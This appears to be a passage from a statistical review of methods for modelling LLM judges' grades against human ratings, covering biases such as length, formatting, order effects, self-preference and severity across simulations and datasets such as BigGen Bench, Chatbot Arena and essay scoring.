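The estimates of γ stay accurate because the covariates are symmetric around zero. The squared term is equally large at very high and very low values of γᵀX, so it is uncorrelated with the covariates and doesn't change the slope of the best-fitting line. In Bridge, it acts as an unmodelled residual in the link, which inflates β.

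For the larger distortions, the error in β is close to δ², roughly what random variation with a standard deviation of δ would cause. The formula as written would produce errors about 18 times as large, so the researchers apparently rescaled the squared term to have a standard deviation of 1. If so, a distortion with δ = 1 varies as much as the human score.

Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that Bridge still predicts the probabilities "with high accuracy, even under moderate misspecification". Whether an error of 0.077 counts as accurate depends on what it is compared with. In this simulation, an analyst who ignored the judge and gave every response the same average probabilities would have an error of about 0.12. Bridge's error is a fifth of that with δ = 0.25 and almost two-thirds with δ = 1. With δ = 5, the judge's ratings add almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

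They also describe β and the human score as of less interest. But comparing the biases of two judges requires dividing γ by β. With δ = 1, the estimate of β is near 2, so γ/β is about half its true value and the judge appears about half as biased as it is.

Real covariates are often skewed. For example, many responses are fairly short and a few are very long, so standardised length is correlated with its square. If standardised length X follows an exponential distribution and the judge score is Zʰ + X + 0.25X², Bridge would estimate a length coefficient of about 1.5 instead of 1. An analyst could prevent this by adding squared length as a covariate, as Maia Polo and colleagues suggest, but would first have to suspect that the effect of length is nonlinear.

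The simulation also makes the human score independent of the covariates, although people often care about length. It leaves out random noise in the judge score, which would then distort γ too, and any covariate that the analyst failed to measure.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how much unmeasured, systematic errors can distort an estimate. It simulates annotators who record adverse events in a drug trial where the true effect of treatment is 1.0. An annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall but produced worse estimates. One missed events mainly in the treatment group, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in the control group, which gave 1.43. An LLM judge that undervalued one language model's style could distort a comparison in the same way, even if it agreed with people on most responses.

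### Severity, self-preference and agreement

The worked examples in *Skewed Score*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the grader-effect model, also use simulated data. In the first, a person and a judge each grade the same 100 responses from 1 to 10. Dubois and colleagues find that the judge grades lower on the latent scale than the person does, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, and that including the grader improves predictions. When the responses come from two language models, the same analysis identifies the better one. However, the researchers compare these estimates with zero, not with the values used to generate the data, so the examples show how to use the model but don't test how accurately it measures severity.

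Another example uses two judges, each from the same family as one of the language models being graded. Adding terms for each combination of judge and language model improved predictions only slightly. The first judge seemed to favour its own family's model, but the intervals for its two combinations partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data.

Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two estimates differ. If two independent estimates have the same standard error and are three standard errors apart, their 95% intervals overlap, even though the difference between them is 2.1 times its own standard error. A Bayesian analyst can avoid this problem by directly calculating how much the gap between the two language models differs between the judges.

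Dubois and colleagues simulated data with no hierarchical structure for an example with three people and three judges. The hierarchical model predicted about as well as the simpler one, as it should have. Simulation is useful here because researchers can't tell from real data whether a model comparison was right to reject the added complexity.

In the example about agreement, two language models answer four questions 25 times each. Krippendorff's alpha for the grades is below zero, which suggests strong disagreement. Dubois and colleagues then subtract each grader's estimated shift from the latent scores, generate new grades and recalculate alpha. It rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in how severely the graders scored.

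A difference in severity alone can make alpha negative. On a longer scale, a judge could rank the ten aircraft responses exactly as the person does but grade them all three points lower. Alpha would be −0.30, and removing the shift would raise it to 1. The simulated graders also differed mainly in severity, so removing that difference was bound to help. If a judge avoided extreme grades or penalised only certain responses, much of the disagreement would remain after subtracting a constant.

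### Order effects and overconfident rankings

Simulations of pairwise judgments can test whether a study's design allows the model to separate bias from preference. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 comparisons by two people and two LLM judges, one of which favoured the first response. Their method estimated order effects of 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for the biased one. In their model, an effect of 1.40 means that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses about 16 times as often as the second.

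The estimated order effect remained clearly wrong when the judges saw each pair in only one order. When the researchers randomly recoded each tie as a win for one side, the estimated probability of a tie was still about 0.1 too low after 1,000 comparisons. Without a tie option, an analyst can't tell whether a 50–50 split means that people found the responses equal or had strong but opposite preferences.

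Leaving order effects out of the model made its predictions of held-out judgments much worse, lowering the log-likelihood by 0.54 per comparison. Leaving out the human raters' errors lowered it by only 0.03. These figures depend on the biases Zhang and colleagues built into the simulated data, so they don't show that order effects matter more than human error in practice.

Xu and colleagues checked their judge-aware model's confidence intervals on 500 datasets per setting, simulated from the model itself. The 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike, did worse, and its coverage fell further as the number of comparisons grew because its intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

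But the ranking can still be correct when the values are wrong. Every judge in the simulation was equally likely to compare every pair, so the better language model in each pair had the higher expected win rate in the pooled data. With enough comparisons, the ordinary model would rank the language models correctly and misestimate only the gaps between them. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when some judges mainly compare certain pairs.

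### Do judges' grades need an ordinal model?

The tests of Bridge and the grader-effect model don't include a linear model for comparison. Other simulations suggest that, for estimating average human grades, correcting the judge's grades with human labels matters more than treating them as ordinal.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) studied a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the correction averages the judge's grades over all responses, then adds the average difference between human and judge grades (human minus judge) on a random subset that people also rated. Arawjo applied it to nine standard tests, including rank-based ones that use only the order of the grades, and ran each test 200 times on each of 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference between groups. The corrected tests kept their false-positive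 rates close to the intended 5%, while tests on the judge's raw scores often didn't.

On simulated 1-to-5 ratings, the raw scores were most misleading when the judge agreed well with people. For several agreement statistics, including a form of weighted kappa, false positives were most common at values of 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because noise in a judge's ratings masks its bias. When a judge is more consistent, even a slight preference for one group's style can produce a statistically significant difference.

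*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to comparing ordinal and linear methods. In its simulation, a judge grades responses from 1 to 3, while their true quality is continuous. One correction assumes that quality rises by equal steps from grade to grade, and another estimates the average quality for each grade separately. Both produced confidence intervals with the correct coverage even when the steps were unequal, because the human labels corrected the errors introduced by assuming equal steps. However, that assumption made the estimates less precise.

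Treating the grades as equally spaced may lose little information. If the three grades are equally common and correspond to average qualities of 1, 2 and 6, the second step is four times the first, yet a straight line still explains 89% of the variance between the grade averages.

These corrections require only that the human-rated responses be a random sample, so an analyst can use them to estimate which of two systems people would grade higher on average without assuming that people and the judge share a latent score. But explaining why a judge grades differently from people still requires a model of the judge.

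## Fits to existing human-labelled data

Maia Polo and colleagues also fitted these models to two public datasets of responses that people had already judged. They took 695 prompts from BigGen Bench, each with responses from four language models, for a total of 2,780 responses rated from 1 to 5. The prompts cover 77 tasks and nine abilities, such as planning and using tools. For the second dataset, the researchers randomly drew 5,000 single-turn comparisons from a set of 100,000 from Chatbot Arena.

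The six judges date from 2024 and 2025. Three are OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), and one is Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. The other two, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2, are open models trained specifically to evaluate responses. Newer models have since overtaken all six, so the results are more useful for assessing the method than for assessing the judges now in use.

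### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

The researchers first tested how much a small number of human labels could improve a judge's predictions of human judgments. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, fitted Bridge to 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels from the rest, and repeated this with ten random samples. For BigGen Bench, they kept all responses to a prompt in the same part, so the test used only new prompts. They left out the covariates.

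Performance was measured in three ways. Accuracy is how often the category with the highest predicted probability is the one the person chose. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, since −ln *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 but 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often people gave each judgment.

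Maia Polo and colleagues compared Bridge with the judge's raw probabilities and with an ordinary logistic regression that predicts the human category from those probabilities. Averaged over the six judges, both Bridge and the regression beat the raw probabilities on every measure. Bridge was clearly better than the regression on BigGen Bench, but elsewhere it performed about the same or only slightly better.

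The number of parameters may explain the difference between the datasets. On BigGen Bench, which has five grades, Bridge estimates five parameters and the logistic regression estimates 20, which is far too many for 20 labels. On Chatbot Arena, which has three outcomes, Bridge estimates three and the regression estimates six. Bridge could therefore have done better on BigGen Bench because it has fewer parameters, even if its assumption of a shared latent score is wrong.

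Bridge's unordered variant, which doesn't place responses on a single scale, also performed well. Maia Polo and colleagues prefer the ordinal version because it is simpler and easier to interpret, not because it predicted much better. The ordinal version's good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a single scale underlies the grades.

Raw probabilities are also a weak baseline. A judge's probability of giving a 4 describes the judge's own output, and there is no reason to expect it to match the proportion of people who would give a 4. A stronger baseline would ignore the judge and predict every human rating from the overall frequency of each grade. The comparison doesn't include this baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the judge's rating of each response.

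Putting the human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt helped only slightly, although the researchers tried this with just one judge, one split of the data and at most 80 examples. Adding covariates to Bridge lowered cross-entropy further on both datasets and raised accuracy mainly on Chatbot Arena. But the largest gains came without covariates, and that version can't change the judge's ranking of responses as long as β is positive, so most of Bridge's benefit came from better calibration rather than more accurate ranking.

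### Using the judge's written explanation

A judge's explanation may contain information that its score leaves out. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) turns the explanation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. It then fits a regression that predicts the human score from the embedding and the judge's score. Unlike Bridge, this method has no latent score that people and the judge share, and its coefficients have no obvious meaning.

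The tests used two judges, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus, and two datasets with human ratings. Summarize from Feedback contains summaries rated from 1 to 7, and HelpSteer2 contains responses rated on a five-point scale. The regressions were fitted to 859 human ratings from Summarize from Feedback and 2,030 from HelpSteer2. The table gives the results for the version that minimises squared error.

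| Dataset and judge | Mean squared error, before | After | Rank correlation with people, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| HelpSteer2, Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The errors fell sharply, but the corrected scores ranked the summaries slightly worse than the original scores did. Most of the improvement came from fixing the level and spread of the scores. Predictions that have a Pearson correlation of *r* with human scores can't have a mean squared error below (1 − *r*²) times the variance of those scores. For Prometheus on summaries, the corrected predictions have *r* = 0.32 and an error of 2.63, so the variance is at most 2.93. Giving every summary the average human score would produce an error equal to that variance,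 and would therefore achieve at least nine-tenths of the reduction from 6.35 to 2.63. The share is at least four-fifths in all four rows.

The explanations did raise the rank correlations on HelpSteer2. Retraining Prometheus on the same human ratings improved its ranking more, to a correlation of 0.33 on summaries and 0.30 on HelpSteer2, but took at least ten times as long as fitting the regressions. Sahoo and colleagues' best regression beat the original judge with only 86 ratings of summaries or 203 from HelpSteer2, so correcting the level and spread takes few labels.

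The reported gains extend to two sets of pairwise judgments whose correct answers don't come from people. One dataset pairs good responses with deliberately flawed ones, and the other uses rankings by GPT-4. These results measure agreement with a reference, so they aren't evidence about whether LLM judges share a scale with people.

### Where the judges differed from people

Maia Polo and colleagues' second application used all the data to estimate γ, the shift in the judge's score associated with each feature of a response. They began with 47 features. Some were counts, such as the number of words, paragraphs or question marks. Others, such as creativity and coherence, were ratings by GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the judges. They merged closely correlated features, which left 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena, and scaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

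The table shows the main results. Every coefficient is significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. A negative coefficient means the judge gives the feature less credit than people do. The last column is the creativity coefficient divided by the length coefficient.

| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena | Creativity ÷ length |
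|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On this reading, all six judges undervalue length. On Chatbot Arena, they also undervalue creativity and overvalue bold text. Maia Polo and colleagues find the creativity result intuitive because many people visit Chatbot Arena to play with the models, while nobody instructed the judges to reward creativity. On BigGen Bench, neither creativity nor bold text had a significant coefficient for any judge, possibly because the benchmark's rubrics specify what earns each grade and leave less room for taste.

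The length coefficient measures the effect of length with the other features held constant, including the number of paragraphs and line breaks. That number had a positive coefficient for every judge on BigGen Bench, as high as 0.35 for GPT-4.1-nano. Longer responses usually have more paragraphs, so the two effects partly offset each other. The method allows correlations of up to about 0.7 between the features it keeps. Even at that limit, the combined effect for GPT-4.1-nano would still be about −0.58, compared with −0.83 for length alone.

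Agreement among the six judges is also weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be, because all six estimates use the same human labels. If the people who made these 5,000 choices happened to like long responses more than most people do, the length coefficient would be more negative for every judge.

Many coefficients that were significant in the full data were not significant in refits to random fractions of it, and others were significant only in the smaller samples. Of the coefficients that were significant in half the Chatbot Arena data, 39% were not significant in the full data, compared with 10% on BigGen Bench. These checks used a lenient 10% significance level with no correction for multiple tests, so 37 irrelevant features would produce about four false findings per judge.

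Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Chatbot Arena prompts into technical and non-technical ones. For technical prompts, no coefficient was significant after correction, and they suggest that people and judges differ mainly on subjective content. They add that the split reduced statistical power. The estimates themselves give little support to the suggestion:

| Length coefficient | Technical prompts | Non-technical prompts |
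|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.36 | −2.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.03 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.10 | −2.45 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.07 | −1.25 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.92 | −1.67 |

Four of the six judges have nearly the same coefficient for both kinds of prompt. The technical coefficients were also individually significant before the correction. Significance in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and the researchers didn't test the difference directly. The coherence estimates differed more, ranging from −0.55 to −2.24 for technical prompts and from −0.03 to −0.24 for the others. People may have cared more than the judges about coherence in technical answers.

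### The dispute about length

The length result surprised researchers because many earlier studies had found that judges favour long responses. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a judge compares each language model's responses with a baseline's. To correct for the bias towards length, Yann Dubois and others introduced a length-controlled version in 2024, which estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They argued that this brings the leaderboard closer to human preferences.

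Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also fitted Bridge to GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. Its length coefficients were −0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena, similar to those of the other judges. They attribute the conflict to method, since the AlpacaEval analysis aggregates results for whole language models while Bridge analyses individual responses, an approach they consider more direct and reliable.

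The two analyses also measure different things. A judge can favour long responses but less strongly than people do, in which case γ is negative. Removing the judge's preference for length would then remove a preference that people share. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that such corrections could make a judge agree less with people.

More recently, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score is the proportion of pairs in which it preferred the longer response, minus the proportion in which it preferred the shorter one.

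| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of each length score can be as large as 0.14. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude could therefore easily be due to chance, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly positive. In 25 other pairs, one response was a cut-off version of the other. All five judges usually preferred the complete response, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00.

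Judges therefore don't uniformly prefer long responses or short ones. Soumik's length scores don't contradict Bridge's estimates, because Soumik compares judges with an ideal of indifference to length, while Bridge compares them with people. If people liked the padded responses even more than Llama did, Llama's length coefficient in Bridge would be negative on the same pairs.

Soumik had two annotators compare 30 pairs, each with the same content in *markdown* (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose. The annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Bridge's positive coefficients for bold text.

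### How a noisy judge can seem biased

Because Bridge's link has no residual term, a judge that is only noisy can seem to undervalue length. A simplified linear version of the model shows how large this distortion can be and which features it affects. This argument is theoretical and is not a finding about any of the six judges.

Suppose human scores and length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A judge's score is the human score plus noise with a variance of 1. The noise is unrelated to length, so the judge is unbiased.

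Length alone predicts the human score with a slope of 0.5 and leaves a variance of 0.75 unexplained. Among responses of equal length, the judge score therefore contains 0.75 of useful variance and 1 of noise. The best prediction of the human score gives the judge score a weight of 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. It gives length a weight of 0.5 × (1 − 0.43), or 0.29:

predicted Zʰ = 0.43Zˡ + 0.29X.

In Bridge, these weights are 1/β and −γ/β. The estimates are therefore 2.33 instead of 1 for β, and −0.67 instead of 0 for γ. If a judge had a real bias of 0.3 in favour of long responses, the estimate of γ would be −0.37, which has the wrong sign.

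The distortion affects any feature that people like. For any feature, the error in the estimate is the negative of the feature's effect on the human score multiplied by the ratio of the judge's noise variance to the variance in human scores that the features don't explain. If people like creative, well-written and detailed responses, a noisy judge will seem to undervalue creativity, good writing and length. The real estimates have much the same pattern. On BigGen Bench, writing quality had a significant negative coefficient only for GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-v2, the same three judges that had the most negative coefficients for length.

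Judges should be compared on γ/β, but Maia Polo and colleagues' tables report γ without β. GPT-4.1-nano's length coefficient on Chatbot Arena is nearly four times GPT-4.1's, but its β may be larger too. β cancels when one of a judge's coefficients is divided by another. For all six judges, the creativity coefficient is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the length coefficient, so much of the apparent difference between judges could come from differences in β.

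Maia Polo and colleagues take the similar profiles as a sign of common biases that the judges acquired from similar training. Noise in the judges' scores could also explain the similarity. If a judge's scores were pure noise, −γ/β would be the weight of each feature in predicting human choices without any judge. Those weights would be the same for every judge, because every regression uses the same human choices, so the ratios in the table would be identical. An analyst could separate the two explanations by predicting the human choices from the features alone, then checking how much the weights change when the judge score is added. If they hardly change, the coefficients mainly describe human taste.

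Dividing γ by β puts the judges in the same units but doesn't remove the distortion from noise. In the worked example, γ/β is −0.29, although the judge is unbiased. With more noise, the ratio would approach −0.5, so the least reliable judge would still look the most biased.

The result for bold text is harder to attribute to noise, which alone would produce a positive coefficient only if people preferred less bold text, other things being equal. Soumik's annotators had at most a slight preference for markdown, so noise alone would produce a coefficient near zero or slightly below it. A real preference for bold text among the judges is more likely, at least on Chatbot Arena.

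Noise could also help reconcile Bridge with length-controlled AlpacaEval. Averaging a judge's scores over hundreds of responses from one language model removes most of the noise that varies from response to response. A modest bias towards length could therefore show up clearly in comparisons of language models, even if an analysis of single responses gave a negative coefficient. This explanation wouldn't hold if the judge's departures were consistent reactions to a language model's style, because those don't average out.

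The covariates can still be useful for correcting a judge. In the example, people prefer the longer of two responses with the same judge score, so predictions that account for length are more accurate. But it would be a mistake to attribute the improvement to a bias in the judge. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the coefficients only as associations, since nobody changed the responses experimentally.

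### Predicting the judge from people

An analyst can also reverse the regression and predict the judge's rating from the human rating and length. Noise in the human ratings then distorts the length coefficient, while noise in the judge's ratings doesn't, because it affects only the outcome. In the worked example, if one person's rating has an error variance of 1 and the analyst averages three people's ratings, an unbiased judge would get a length coefficient of about +0.15. The two regressions err in opposite directions, so running both is more informative than running just one.

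Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Play Favorites* with a new dataset. Nine language models each answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators rated each response on each of six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then rated all the responses as judges.

The judges' ratings rose with length, as earlier studies had found, but this association "effectively disappears" once the regression includes the average human rating. If people also liked longer responses, noise in the human ratings should have pushed the length coefficient upwards, so these judges show no sign of overvaluing length and may slightly undervalue it. This result matches Bridge's estimates in direction but not in size, as we would expect if noise had exaggerated Bridge's estimates. The comparison is rough because the two studies used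 different judges, prompts and units.

### Do judges favour their own responses?

Spiliopoulou and colleagues mainly wanted to measure *self-bias*, a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than equally good ones from other language models. Their paper, *Play Favorites*, provides evidence from real ratings. The grader-effect model can also estimate self-bias, but Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data, and their institute's 2026 conference paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also describes its examples as simulated.

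The regression relates each judge's ratings to the average human rating through a constant, which represents the judge's severity, and a slope, which represents how strongly the judge responds to quality as people see it. A self-bias term applies only to the judge's own responses, and another term applies to responses from other language models by the same developer. A judge that is lenient towards all responses therefore gets a higher constant, not a higher self-bias.

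GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own responses higher than the human ratings could explain. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own developer, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

The effects are small but could change a ranking. Most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1, and the self-bias was about as large as a 0.02 difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main analysis treats grades as equally spaced numbers. Self-bias remained positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted an ordered logit to each quality separately, so the result doesn't seem to come from assuming equal spacing.

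Errors in the human ratings are a more serious concern. If GPT-4o's responses are better than the noisy human ratings indicate, GPT-4o will seem to favour itself even if it judges fairly, because it will rate its responses above what the human ratings predict. Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings averaged only 0.28. If that is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average of three is about 0.54. Nearly half of any real difference in quality would then appear as self-bias. This would make strong models seem to favour themselves and weak ones seem to mark themselves down, as Llama 3 8B did.

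Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in human ratings can inflate their estimates. When they replaced the human ratings with the average rating from judges made by other developers, the results were similar. An average of several judges is probably less noisy than ratings from three people, so this is evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, although preferences shared by judges from different developers weaken it. Noise also poorly explains the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was an old model by then and unlikely to have given better responses than average.

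Human graders have a firmer standard for mathematical proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), three LLM judges graded language models' solutions to problems from the USA Math Olympiad, using a marking scheme of the official kind and a verified solution. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the human grades than the other two, but it gave solutions by OpenAI models 41.3% more points. Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, gave them 3.7% fewer.

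The percentages can mislead because the scores were low, so a few extra points could be a large percentage increase. The other two judges inflated scores by a factor of up to 22, which is possible only if people gave some solvers less than a twentieth of the available points. Even so, the judge with the best overall agreement had the largest apparent preference for its own developer's models. An analyst who chose a judge by agreement alone would therefore have picked the one most likely to distort a comparison between developers.

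## Studies in which people and LLM judges rate the same items

Several problems in fitting these models to existing data arise because each response has too few human ratings. If many people and LLM judges rate the same items, an analyst can begin to separate a rater's severity and considered opinions from momentary noise.

Suppose ten raters grade the same hundred responses about aircraft. The analyst estimates each response's latent score from all ten grades, then looks at how each rater's grades depart from it. Consistently lower grades indicate severity, grades that rise only slowly with the latent score indicate low discrimination, and giving a 4 wherever the others give a 5 indicates a different use of the categories. If the raters share a scale, these differences and random noise should explain all the departures. They couldn't explain the disagreement if historians consistently preferred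 one group of responses and casual readers preferred another.

These estimates are only relative to the other raters, so they still can't distinguish a judge's lower opinion of every response from higher cutoffs.

### Two models for many raters

The *many-facet Rasch model* comes from educational testing, where examiners often mark the same scripts. It compares each category with the one below it:

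log(*P*ₖ/*P*ₖ₋₁) = *Z* − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here *P*ₖ is the probability of category *k*, *Z* is the item's latent score and ρ is the rater's severity. δ is the question's difficulty, which matters when raters answer several questions about each item. For example, few social media comments call for genocide, so a question about genocide has a high difficulty. τₖ is the threshold between category *k* and the category below.

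Samejima's *graded response model* keeps the cutoffs of the ordered logit and adds a discrimination *a*:

*P*(*Y* ≥ *k*) = σ(*a*(*Z* − *b*ₖ)).

With *a* = 1, this is the plain ordered logit.

| | Plain ordered logit | Many-facet Rasch | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds compare | All categories on either side of a cutoff | Two neighbouring categories | All categories on either side of a cutoff |
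| Order of thresholds | Always increasing | Any | Always increasing |
| Discrimination | Same for every rater | Same for every rater | Can differ |
| Severity | Only if the analyst adds it | A separate term | Part of each rater's cutoffs |

The Rasch model deliberately leaves out discrimination. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that Rasch analysts treat a poor fit as information about the questions or raters, rather than adding parameters to improve the fit. Equal discrimination also gives severity a single meaning. If two raters have the same cutoff but different discriminations, the one with the higher discrimination is harsher on weak responses and more generous to strong ones, so neither is more severe on all responses.

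Rasch thresholds can be *disordered*, meaning that a higher category has a lower threshold than the category below it. The table shows the effect on an item in the middle of a three-category scale, where *Z* − δ − ρ is 0.

| Thresholds | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1, then −1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When thresholds are disordered, raters seldom choose the middle category, even for a middling item. An ordered logit gives the same probabilities for this item with cutoffs at −0.31 and 0.31, which are in the right order but close together. Disordered thresholds therefore indicate a little-used category, and the grades may still be intervals of a continuous score.

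### Separate scales for people and judges

One way to test for a shared scale is to fit separate models to the human and LLM ratings and compare the results. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether the comment is negative to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. People wrote these comments, but the measurement problem is the same as for AI outputs.

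The comments fell in a similar order on the human and judge scales, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. They ranged from supportive remarks to calls for mass killing, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to reach.

The two scales differed more in the difficulty of the questions. Questions about respect, attacks and insults were about equally far apart on both scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the judges' scale. Less noise in the judges' answers can't explain this pattern, because it would have increased all the distances.

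Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the judges read the severe questions more literally than people do. One comment abusively told an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine judges did. Nearly everyone agreed that another comment, about disabled people, was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, while only one judge did. The judges also applied the overall label of hate speech more readily than their other answers predicted. A judge can therefore order comments much as people do and still understand individual questions differently.

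*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* found a much weaker match between human and judge ratings of news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, then rated the same summaries. The human and judge estimates of summary quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.372. The reliability of the estimates was 0.86 for people and 0.95 for judges, so correcting for random error would raise the correlation only to about 0.41.

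Restricting the judges to the seven with at least 7 billion parameters raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.41. Also restricting the people to the three experts raised it to 0.69. Restricting the human panel had a much larger effect than restricting the judges, which fits Narayanan's argument that agreement depends on the panel as well as the judge.

### Anchoring judges to the human scale

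Scales fitted separately have different zero points, so comparing them can't establish whether judges are more severe than people. *Anchoring* solves this by fixing the latent scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimating only the judges' severities and the thresholds. This assumes that judges and people share a scale, so it is more convincing for the hate-speech comments, where the separate scales matched well, than it would be for the summaries.

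Sachdeva and Boudol anchored the judges on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine judges were less severe than the median person, with estimates from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Higher categories mean more hateful, so a less severe judge is more likely to rate a comment as hateful. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 3.6 times those of a rater with a severity of 0. Across 33 language models, more capable models tended to have higher severity, closer to people's (correlation 0.52).

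These severities depend on the questionnaire as well as the judge. When the researchers put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, GPT-OSS 120B's severity rose by about 0.6, from −0.76 to roughly GPT-5.4's original level. Asking each question in a separate prompt lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. Severity also varied with the comment's target. All nine judges flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted.

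### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli measured severity on 2,377 student essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam and 1,400 were in English. The panel had twelve judges from four companies, and each judge scored each essay at least three times. (One judge had no English scores, because its provider withdrew access during the study.)

On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient LLM judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the judges' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will usually have a wider spread than two people, but the judges' standard deviation, which allows for the difference in number, was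 still 8 to 15 times as large.

Because each judge scored each essay repeatedly, Sunkavalli could separate lasting differences of opinion from random variation. Differences between essays accounted for 60% of the variance in scores, differences in the judges' severity for 17%, and random variation between repeated scores for 8%. Another 14% came from judges consistently scoring particular essays higher or lower than their severity predicted. Some of that 14% may reflect differences in discrimination, but the rest is the kind of residual that Bridge leaves out of its link.

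The same figures imply that two judges' scores would correlate at about 0.8 without the random variation. The judges' correlations with the human scores were much lower, partly because of errors in the human scores, since each essay had only one, from an online marking service. If those scores had a reliability of 0.7, removing their error would raise a correlation of 0.52 to about 0.62. That is still well below 0.8, so the judges seem to share standards that the human markers didn't share.

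Correcting for severity removed only part of the error. After Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Also allowing each judge a different slope lowered it to 154.

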